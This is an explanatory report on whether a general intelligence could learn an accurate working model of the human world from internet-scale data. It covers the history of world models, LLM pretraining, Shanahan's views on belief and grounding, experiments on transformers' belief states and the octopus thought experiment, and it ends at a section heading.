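# Could a general intelligence learn an accurate working model of the human world from internet-scale data?

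## What would count as an accurate working model of the human world?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation that a system can use to infer the state of its surroundings and predict what would happen next, including the effects of its own actions. A working model is a world model that is imperfect and incomplete but good enough to guide reasoning and action. Developers now train very large neural networks on text, images and video from the internet, and researchers disagree about whether this gives a network a working model of physical and social life or only many shortcuts that happen to work. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

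*The Space of Possible Minds* (Murray Shanahan, 2018) defines a general intelligence as one that can solve problems and reach goals in a wide variety of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Most environments that matter to people contain other people, so a model of the human world has to cover customs, promises and other people's beliefs as well as falling objects and spilling liquids.

### What researchers mean by a world model

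The idea of a working model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that a mind translates events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation or an act. This lets an engineer work out in her head that a bridge will bear a train, without building several to see which collapse. Craik compared this to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but predicts the height of the water by combining oscillations the way the tide does. He called such devices working models and added that each must fail in some respect because it differs from the thing it imitates. The tide predictor, for example, cannot predict the temperature of the water. So a model can be accurate only in the respects that some purpose requires.

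Around 1990, researchers began to build networks that learned a world model from experience. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, trained one network to model how an agent's inputs depend on its actions, and used it to improve a second network that chose the actions. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, used a learned model to plan in a robotics task and to balance a pole. This work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. The term "world model" still has a narrow meaning in that field. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a learned function that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), together with a predictor of the score.

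In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber illustrate the parts of a working model with a simulated racing car. They recorded 10,000 runs of the car under random controls. One network learned to compress each video frame into 32 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action taken. A small controller with 867 adjustable values learned to steer using information from both networks. With only the compressing network, the car wobbled through corners and averaged 632 points. Adding the predictive network raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model and then moved it to the actual game.

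People use the term "world model" more loosely for large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. An LLM has no separate module for predicting the results of actions, so the question is whether its internal activity represents the situation that a text describes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation as a world model if it captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions.

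Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the loose sense precise, deliberately leaving out the effects of actions. A network turns observations of a world into outputs through internal activity. By their definition, it contains a world model if a simple function of that activity, such as a weighted sum, matches a simplified description of the world. In their example, the internal activity of a robot vacuum cleaner's network gives the robot's place on a floor plan, which is enough to determine how the robot should move. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could do the modelling itself. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function could get the same answer from the raw input. High accuracy is not enough for them, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking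 up the moves in a stored table, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, and Mitchell illustrates his ranking with models of the solar system. A look-up table holds stored answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but predicting where Mercury will be tomorrow takes an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. An LLM could contain a map without containing a simulator, so someone who finds the first and someone who denies the second may both be right.

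### Four tests for a working model

A system with a working model of a person carrying a full cup of coffee into a crowded room should pass four tests: coverage, coherence, response to intervention and use in action.

Coverage means that the model includes the facts that matter. Some are physical: the coffee is hot, the cup has no lid, and a jolt will spill the coffee. Others are social: the guests with their backs turned do not know that the cup is coming, a stranger will be annoyed if coffee lands on his shirt, and saying "excuse me" usually makes people step aside. The model can leave out facts that don't matter here, such as the pattern on the cup.

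Coherence requires a model to expect the same things from a situation however it came about. The person may have filled the cup in the kitchen and then walked in, or walked in with an empty cup and had a friend fill it. Either way, there is now a full cup in a crowded room, and the model's expectations should be the same. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this for worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers such a world if, after any sequence of events that leads to a given state, the continuations it allows are exactly those possible from that state. It can go wrong by treating two routes to the same state differently, or by failing to tell two states apart.

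Vafa and colleagues also show why a good record of predicting the next step is weak evidence of coherence. They imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, until the whole grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Nearly perfect prediction of the next step therefore guarantees very little about whether a program has recovered the rules, although perfect prediction would guarantee that it had. Similarly, in a story about a woman carrying a cup, "She walked on" is a fair continuation whether the cup is full or empty, and the difference shows only when somebody bumps into her.

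The third test is whether a system can predict the effect of an intervention, which means changing something by acting on it rather than just observing it. Suppose that in recorded accounts, people who walk slowly with a cup spill more often than people who stride, because people slow down when a cup is very full. A system that had learned only this association would expect slowing down to cause spills, whereas one that passes the test would know that walking more slowly with the same cup, equally full, makes a spill less likely.

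The last test is whether the system uses what it has encoded when it acts, for example by waiting for a gap, keeping to the wall, pouring a little out first or asking people to make way. A robot must also correct its grip in time. *General agents contain world models* (2025) connects this test to the others. It proves that if an agent can fully observe the state of its environment, and its performance stays within a set limit of the best possible over a sufficiently varied set of goals, then the way it chooses actions must encode an accurate predictive model of that environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. Both papers show that competent action requires a model, but not that a system with the right information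 will use it when choosing how to act.

A model of the human world should be judged against a competent adult in ordinary situations, not against perfection. Even an experienced waiter can't predict where each drop of a spilled drink will land, or which guest is about to step backwards. A system could meet this standard for spilled coffee but not for office politics.

### How developers train a large language model

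Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list, often of around 100,000 entries. The LLM takes the tokens so far and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. After "He walked slowly so that the coffee would not", a well-trained model gives "spill" a high probability and "vote" almost none. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text.

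The penalty for each guess is its surprise, measured in bits. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the surprise is 1 bit; at one quarter it is 2 bits, and at one in 1,024 it is 10. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the average over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the tokens to the right of the bar are those that precede it in the text. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 16.6 bits per token. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates a small change to each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them) that would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The loss never reaches zero because some text can't be reliably predicted, such as the name a novelist gives a new character.

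The formula has no terms for cups, rooms or people. Zhu points out that next-token prediction is not designed to teach how an environment behaves, though the text itself is full of events, actions and their consequences.

Engineers call this first and largest stage pretraining. It produces a model that continues text of any kind, good or bad. In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its own attempts, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. Reinforcement learning gives the model some experience of acting, so a finished chatbot's success is not automatically evidence of what a model can learn from stored data through pretraining alone.

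### What internet-scale data contains

Internet-scale data means stored text, code, images, audio and video in the quantities found on the public internet and in similar archives. Most of the text is web pages. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes one small research mix, selected for quality: 60 per cent web data, 20 per cent mathematics, 7 per cent Wikipedia, 5 per cent scientific and technical papers, and 2 per cent posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Developers also add synthetic text, which is written by other models and so records the world only indirectly. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe that is entirely synthetic.

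Training datasets have grown quickly. Researchers trained the Pythia models, released in 2023, on about 300 billion tokens (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, 2026). Dolma, an open dataset cited in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), holds three trillion. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 17,000 years to finish it. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Many leading laboratories no longer publish how many tokens they use. The stock of usable human text is finite. Models can also train on video, and Meta's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of it.

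### From hand-written common sense to learning from data

For several decades researchers expected to write the model themselves. Gary Marcus points out in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* that Alan Turing's 1949 chess program kept a model of the board and updated it after every move. Everyday life is much harder to describe completely than a chessboard. In the late 1950s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program that would reason from ordinary facts stated in formal logic. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and the program would deduce from facts about desks, cars and roads that he should walk to his car and drive.

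Even very short texts depend on a lot of unstated knowledge. In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas recounts a story from AI researcher Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Janet and Penny are shopping for presents for Jack. Janet suggests a top, but Penny objects that he already has one. To understand the objection, a reader has to know that a second top would make a poor present, which the story never says.

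Patrick Hayes addressed the physical side of the problem in his "Naive Physics Manifesto". Shanahan, who counts it among the classic papers of AI, describes it as a programme for formalising the basic concepts of common sense, including liquids, pouring, containers, space and time. This is hard even for a full cup of coffee. A rule that coffee leaves a tilted cup needs exceptions for lids, small angles and frozen coffee, and each exception introduces further concepts that need their own rules. The largest attempt to write such rules despite the difficulty was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff eventually entered millions of everyday facts and rules by hand.

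People could inspect hand-written models, and a fact about containers, once stated, could be used for cups, baths and harbours. But Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts how poorly these models scaled. SHRDLU, a well-known program of the late 1960s, could determine whether a pyramid can support a block, but only in a miniature world of toy blocks. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models altogether, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Shanahan also later moved away from logic-based AI.

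In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued instead that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They also argued that researchers should learn from the unlabelled text of the web, errors and all, before trying to write elegant theories of it. They observed that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced further than many tasks that look easier, and attributed this to the many examples available, since people produce transcripts and translations every day for their own purposes. They also cited a Google collection drawn from a trillion words, which listed how often each sequence of up to five words occurred.

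Their evidence was strong for tasks in which success means matching what people would have written, but it did not extend to world models. A table of five-word sequences cannot keep track of a cup that somebody filled a page earlier, however much text is used to build it.

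## What did Murray Shanahan argue?

Murray Shanahan is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has also worked for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He learned the field from McCarthy and other builders of logic-based AI, and used logic to represent actions, events and space before turning to computer models of the brain. He argues that a machine can learn a great deal about the world from recordings that other people made, but that we should hesitate to say it believes anything about the world until it can check its words against the world for itself.

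### Brains, bodies and internet video

Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) has one chapter on copying a brain and another on engineering an AI. The "singularity" is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence would abruptly transform human life.

The case for copying the brain starts from the premise that physical processes in the brain determine what people do. Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, reports Shanahan's conclusion that the obstacles are technological, not conceptual. Computers could already simulate the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain, but nobody had mapped how those neurons connect. To get from a mouse to human-level AI, engineers would have to add billions of neurons and new parts, such as a module for language. Perkowitz notes that Shanahan admits this relies on unspecified future breakthroughs. The copied brain would also need something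 to control, and according to Wyatt's (2020) review of *The Technological Singularity*, engineers could connect it to a robot or to a virtual body with an environment to explore.

A copied brain would come with much of what evolution gave the animal for dealing with its surroundings, but an AI engineered from scratch would have to learn about cups, doors and neighbours some other way. While he was writing the book, Shanahan said in an interview with Richard Bright, *The Brain and its Embodiment*, that a body was "a very good place to start" for AI. He reasoned that brains evolved to help animals find food, avoid predators and handle objects, so even the highest intellectual achievements may rest on the ability to move things around.

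Shanahan was no longer sure that a body was necessary. He argued that the internet held so many videos, pictures and texts about people dealing with the world that a machine without a body could learn a lot from them. He called this "a kind of vicarious embodiment". But he thought it was not obvious that this would be enough to reach human-level AI, and he thought a machine might need to gain its own experience by interacting with the world.

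Shanahan made this hedged statement before the first LLMs and offered no experiment to support it, but it is close to the question researchers now ask about pretraining. In terms of the four tests, he was fairly confident about coverage, since kitchen videos show a lot about pouring. He was unsure whether watching other people pour would be enough for a machine that had to act.

### What the Atari system lacked

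In his 2018 talk, Shanahan described running DQN, a DeepMind program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning from the screen image and the score. He watched it learn Space Invaders, in which the player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. For hours the gun flickered about uselessly. The program eventually became very good, but it had learned so slowly that he was convinced it had no real understanding of the game. A person, by contrast, sees moving objects and quickly picks up small rules about what follows what.

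Shanahan thought DQN lacked knowledge made of reusable parts. Logic-based AI had this property, which researchers call compositionality. A statement such as "the cup is on the table" has separate parts for the cup, the table and the relation between them, and a program can reuse those parts to represent a cup on a shelf or a book on the table. Shanahan wanted neural networks that could build and recombine such parts. He does not make the link himself, but such parts should also help a system to be general in his sense, since in an unfamiliar environment it has to use what it learned elsewhere.

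His evidence for this diagnosis was weak. DQN's slow learning shows how much experience it needed, but not what its network represented by the end. The comparison with people is also uneven, because an adult new to Space Invaders has decades of experience with moving objects and has probably seen someone aim at something, while DQN started from random settings and learned only from its own play. Stored data might give a network some of that background, but whether the network would store it in reusable parts is a separate question.

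### Knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda

By 2022, LLMs had gone far beyond the five-word tables that Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had praised. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2024), Shanahan took up their phrase "the unreasonable effectiveness of data". He was surprised that performance improved with the size of the training set, that new abilities appeared in jumps as models grew, and that a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people could be reduced to predicting the next token. He worried that this success would tempt people to say that LLMs "know" and "believe" things without considering how they work.

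Shanahan's argument begins with prompts such as "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which an LLM will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". He says that we are really asking the model which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the vast public stock of human text, rather than asking about history. The same is true when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". The model performs the same operation in all three cases, though they are quite different to a human reader, because Armstrong was a real man, the Shire is a fictional place, and "little star" is just how the rhyme goes.

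He then compares two conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on an LLM, and gets the same answer. It would be natural for her to say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

Bob, however, understands that a person has asked him something and that his reply will affect what she believes. He can also check whether his reply is true by looking it up, asking someone who knows, arguing about it, or going to see for himself. BOT consists of an LLM and software that manages the turns of the conversation. The software adds Alice's question to the end of a hidden introduction, which describes a conversation with a clever AI and gives a few sample questions and answers. The model then continues this document, as it might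 continue a film script.

Shanahan is willing to allow that an LLM knows which words tend to follow which. But he says that knowing "Burundi" probably comes next in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing where Burundi is. He calls confusing the two a category mistake, which means treating one kind of thing as if it were another. In his nursery rhyme example, a model can have learned that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words do not state anything.

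Shanahan distinguishes the "bare-bones" LLM, which is only the network's architecture and trained parameters, from the whole system that engineers build around it. He thinks the idea of belief makes no sense for the bare model. He thinks it does make sense for the whole system, but that a system as simple as BOT still has no beliefs, because it cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do.

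Shanahan also considers whether training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, if such mechanisms were the best way to predict text. He accepts that an LLM encodes knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, and that it may encode kinds of knowledge about everyday life that no encyclopedia contains. But saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. He says that a belief about the shared world must be able to change in response to evidence from that world, and an LLM has no access to anything outside itself against which to check its words.

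This draws on an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Shanahan (2012) explained the remark by saying that understanding depends on a shared "form of life", which includes biology, values and culture. In the 2022 paper, he says that people and LLM-based systems do not share a form of life.

### Pictures, robots and logic

Much of *Talking About Large Language Models* is about systems that engineers build by adding to an LLM. Shanahan agrees that if such a system regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected the LLM's stored associations to match, it would be more tempting to say that the system has beliefs, though not that the LLM does.

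Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, raise a different problem. If such a model receives a picture of a dog and produces the words "This is a picture of a dog", it may be responding to something that often appears near dogs, such as a kennel, and it could then report a dog when the kennel is empty. Shanahan says that the link between the picture and the words is mere correlation, whereas the link between the world and human talk about it is causal. He would be less worried about a system that made guesses about an image, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and retrained itself to avoid the false ones.

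The contrast is less sharp than Shanahan makes it. People write "my dog" under photographs because they have seen the dog, so a causal chain runs from dogs, through the people who saw them, to the model's words. Shanahan makes a similar point in a footnote, where he writes that perception connects an LLM's symbols to things only "indirectly and parasitically", through the humans who wrote the training data. He earlier gave the same idea a more favorable name, "vicarious embodiment". How serious the kennel problem is also depends on the data, because a network that relied on kennels would do badly on a collection with many dogs on beaches and sofas.

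Shanahan's example of a system with a body is SayCan, which Google researchers built in 2022 to control a robot that does simple household jobs. If a user asks it to deal with a spilled drink, the LLM scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. These scores don't depend on whether there is a sponge in the room. A separate part of the system uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether each action is feasible at that moment, and the robot attempts the action with the highest combined score.

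Shanahan accepts that one could call the words in SayCan grounded, since they link perception and action. But its LLM learned language from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them, and the robot uses language only to take instructions and describe its own simple actions. SayCan also matters to this report because a model trained on stored text supplied knowledge about spills and sponges that helped a robot act, but the model was useless without a second source of information about the room.

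Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether LLMs reason than whether they have beliefs. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. Since logic does not depend on what the statements are about, an LLM's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons. Shanahan also denies that LLMs merely paste together fragments of their training text. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", a model can continue "crick, crack ->" with "cruck", and he thinks it plausible that a large enough model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns.

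Shanahan doubts whether an LLM's reasoning can be fully trusted. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, so each step of its computation corresponds to a valid step of inference. An LLM produces text that resembles good arguments and is often valid, but its validity isn't guaranteed. Asked whether larger models might one day become as reliable as a theorem prover, he answers "Maybe". He says researchers would have to look inside an LLM and find a mechanism that follows the logic before anyone could fully trust it to work alone.

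### A ladder of systems

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of his earlier paper, that an LLM is *just* a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. He says he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. His interest is in how people should use words. When he wrote that LLMs do not literally have beliefs, he meant that it is not always appropriate to use the word "belief" about what an LLM says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing.

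He also sets out more plainly the order of the earlier paper's examples, which starts with the bare model and moves through systems for which the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. The bare model does nothing until somebody puts it in a larger program. A conversational agent adds one loop that draws words from the model until the reply is complete, and another that alternates between the user and the program. Next come models that take in images, then systems that can do more than produce text, such as retrieve web pages or run programs, and finally systems that control a robot or a character in a simulated world.

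Shanahan gives the example of someone asking whether a pot is full of water. A person can walk over, look in and come back with the answer. For Shanahan, the word "belief" originally applied to situations like this, in which someone finds something out and then speaks and acts differently. A simple conversational agent can't check like this, however good its conversation. The table applies the example to every rung, which Shanahan does not do.

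| System | What it adds | How it could find out whether the pot is full |
|---|---|---|
| Bare LLM | Probabilities for the next token | It has no way to find out |
| Conversational agent | Exchanges with a user | By asking the user |
| Model that takes images | Visual input | From a photograph that somebody provides |
| Agent with tools | Fetching web pages, running code | From a camera or sensor connected to the internet |
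| Embodied agent | A robot, or a body in a simulated world | By going to look |

### Belief and capability

As clarified, Shanahan's argument has little bearing on what LLMs can do. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor worked without having beliefs about the sea or taking part in the human practice of telling truth from falsehood. Similarly, a network could represent where countries are, how coffee spills and why strangers get annoyed, and meet the tests of coverage and coherence, without having beliefs in Shanahan's sense. Having beliefs doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Bob's beliefs about African geography are often false. Shanahan also says he is not arguing that an LLM-based system could never, in principle, deserve to be described in terms of belief or reason.

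The "Twinkle, twinkle" example shows that predicting a word differs from knowing a fact, but not that a network can get good at predicting words without representing facts. Very little else depends on "little" following "Twinkle, twinkle", whereas Burundi's position affects what people write about border crossings, refugees, rivers, trade and the drive south from Kigali. A network that predicts all of that text well may do so by encoding something like a map. Linguists and philosophers have argued about this at length, notably over Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story of an octopus that learns to imitate messages passing through an undersea cable.

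In one sentence of the 2022 paper, Shanahan makes a claim about mechanisms, writing that whatever goes on inside a bare LLM cannot in itself be sensitive to whether the word sequences it predicts are true. This is correct in one sense, because the parameters don't change if the world changes after training. But the network could still have an internal marker that usually differs between true statements and false ones. On many subjects, people write true sentences more often than false ones, and they contradict, correct and mock the false ones, so text contains evidence about which is which. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network has learned from that evidence.

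In *LLMs Are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosophers Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Alex Grzankowski accept that engineers build LLMs to predict tokens and train them on their success at it. But they argue that reducing an LLM to this loses important explanations of what the model does. They compare this to the gene's-eye view in biology, which explains evolution by how successfully genes are copied. Even if this view correctly explains why birds have wings, someone who wants to know how a bird stays in the air has to study the wings. Similarly, knowing that training rewarded a network for accurate predictions tells us little about how the network makes them.

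This is a good reply to the reductionist view, but Shanahan does not hold that view, and he says so in the passage where he cites the three philosophers. He had also written in 2022 that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. The remaining dispute is whether the word "belief" suits a system that can converse but cannot go and check things for itself. The reply only removes one reason for ruling out in advance that an LLM has a world model, and does not establish that any LLM has one.

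The 2022 paper's account of adjusting a model to suit human raters has aged less well. Shanahan concludes that the result is still a model of human text, "slightly skewed" towards what the raters like. In his example, the original model might produce either praise or abuse of an invented politician, Boris Frump. After training on the judgements of raters who prefer neutrality, it produces a description of him as a well-known politician. This account describes training on people's preferences reasonably well, but it fits less well when developers reward a model because its program passed a set of tests, since whether the program works doesn't depend on what people usually write or like to read.

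### Where tool-using agents stand

AI agents that search the web, run programs and read the results belong on the fourth rung of the ladder, one rung below systems with bodies. Within a computer, such an agent can do something very like looking into the pot. If asked whether a file is empty, it can open the file and check. If its program crashes, it can read the error message and try something else. For most facts beyond the computer, it still relies on what other people have written or recorded. Alice will still remember next week what she learned about Burundi, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed while an agent is working, so what the agent finds is lost when the task ends unless the system saves it.

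Shanahan's ladder sorts systems by the kind of contact they have with the world, which affects whether they can correct their own mistakes. It does not measure their ability, or how much of the human world they have already modelled correctly before they start observing it. SayCan is on the top rung because it has a robot's body, but it could carry out only a small number of simple actions. An agent with no body may be able to draft a contract, find the fault in a large program or explain why a guest took offence.

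## Does predicting text require a model of what the text is about?

People write about things that happen around them. A nurse notes a patient's temperature, and a guest apologises for spilled coffee. What they write depends on the patient and the coffee, so a predictor that could work out their state from the earlier text should do better than one that had learned only which words tend to go together. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a strong version of this argument in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He extended this to the writers, since their thoughts and feelings also affect what they write.

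The argument is about hidden state, meaning facts the text does not give directly but which affect what words come next. For example, in a story that mentions only a jolt and a stained shirt, one hidden fact is whether the cup was full.

### How much prediction rewards a model of the world

The loss, or average surprise per token, has two parts. If P stands for the actual probabilities of the tokens in a body of text, given what precedes them, and Q for the model's probabilities, then

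H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The left side is the cross-entropy, which the training loss estimates. H(P) is the entropy of the text, the surprise that remains even for a predictor with exactly the right probabilities, because a writer could have continued in several ways. D(P‖Q) is the divergence of the model from the text, the average of log₂(P/Q) over the tokens that occur. It is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities match the actual ones.

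Training can't reduce the entropy, so it improves predictions only by reducing the divergence. Suppose the next word depends on whether a cup is full, and the earlier text contains enough clues to tell. A model that ignores those clues assigns the wrong probabilities to the next word, which adds to its divergence. If the earlier text contains no clues, the uncertainty is part of the entropy and no model can remove it.

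A simple example shows how much a model can gain by tracking what a text describes. Suppose a text is about somebody playing with a lamp. In every 100 tokens, it mentions several bouts of switch-pressing, each with a random number of presses, and then reports whether the lamp is on. The lamp's state changes only if the total number of presses since the last report is odd. Over a long text, "on" and "off" are equally common, so a model that only counts word frequencies gives each a probability of one half, and its surprise at each report is 1 bit. A model that starts from the previous report and tracks the switch gives the correct word a probability of 1, so its surprise is 0 bits. With one report per 100 tokens, the gain is 0.01 bit per token.

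Training therefore rewards a model of the lamp, but only slightly. If the other tokens had an average loss of 3 bits, tracking the lamp would reduce the total loss by about a third of one per cent. A network could reduce its loss far more by learning grammar and common phrases, and would probably learn those first. If the text reported on the lamp only once in 10,000 tokens, the gain would fall to 0.0001 bit per token. Still, a trillion tokens with a report in every hundred would contain ten billion reports, so a large network trained for long enough might learn even a weak regularity.

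The lamp is also hard to learn because a partial model of it is useless. If a network misses one series of presses, and the number of presses in it is as likely to be odd as even, its answer will be no better than chance. Partial models of many everyday things still help. For example, a network that has learned only that cups tend to be emptier after people drink from them already predicts a little better than one that hasn't.

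Training also rewards a network for learning only the facts that affect the words. A network could predict every report perfectly by storing whether the lamp is on, without representing light, heat or electricity. A more varied collection would also include sentences about rooms going dark and fingers burned on bulbs. Many different sentences would then depend on the same facts, just as many depend on Burundi's position. This is the best reason to expect more from internet-scale data than from any single kind of text.

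### Transformers trained on a known process

Nobody can list the hidden states behind the internet, but researchers can build a small process with known hidden states and look for those states inside a network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The residual stream is the set of internal numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

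The paper's example is a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). The hidden state is the position in this cycle, which someone who starts reading in the middle has to infer from the digits. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The reader should therefore give 0 and 1 equal probability in both cases, but the predictions for the following digit differ. After "01", that digit must be 0, while after "10", it has a three in four chance of being 1.

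An ideal reader's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. The rule for updating it after a token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is the old list, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that each hidden state produces x and leads to each possible next state. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so dividing by it makes the new list sum to one. Ideal prediction thus requires learning how the process works and working out its current state from its output so far.

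In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal reader's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The transformer received only the tokens. Shai and colleagues looked for weighted sums of the 64 numbers in its final layer that matched the ideal reader's beliefs, and recovered the fractal. Weights fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a single point, so the fractal was not just a product of their fitting method.

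Another of their processes resembles the lamp. It produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, just as a lamp that starts off is on after an odd number of presses. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between its internal states, compared with 31 per cent for differences in next-token predictions. The information about beliefs was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

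Information that does not help predict the next token may help predict a later one, so a predictor that discards it can do worse later. A theorem shows that a recurrent network, which carries one running state forward, must keep everything relevant to all later tokens to make the best possible next-token predictions. The theorem does not transfer as easily to transformers, which can look back at all the earlier tokens, so the evidence for them is experimental.

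In follow-up work that Shai and colleagues cite, Keenan Pepper found the same belief states in recurrent networks. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the three-digit process perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs in a form that weighted sums can recover. A network can therefore predict perfectly without storing its beliefs in this form, although ordinary training did produce it in the cases they studied.

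These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Ordinary language would involve far more hidden states than any transformer has internal numbers, so an LLM could represent beliefs about them only in compressed form, and the theory doesn't yet predict what the LLM would leave out. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether their network used the beliefs to make its predictions. Their result makes it more plausible that an LLM learns to track a cup or a lamp, but direct evidence has to come from richer settings, such as the board-game and map experiments in the next section.

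### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Tracking an abstract process falls short of understanding a sentence about coffee. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", their intent concerns an actual window, which is not part of the text.

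In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk with A well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Later an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, an early LLM, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

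Some of this follows from their definition. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that has received only language has never observed that link. But they also predict that the octopus's replies will eventually go wrong, and this prediction matters more for a working model. They reason that people keep saying new things about new situations, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that the octopus infers from the messages how things on the islands behave and uses that to answer new messages.

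The octopus also differs from an LLM in that it has overheard only two people, while internet text includes building instructions, failed attempts at following them, and advice on surviving bear attacks. Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly. This does not refute Bender and Koller, whose argument covers only systems trained on form, because developers also train those chatbots on human feedback and often on images. But it does show that failing to answer such a question was a weakness of GPT-2, not of language models in general.

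### What a learner can get from true statements

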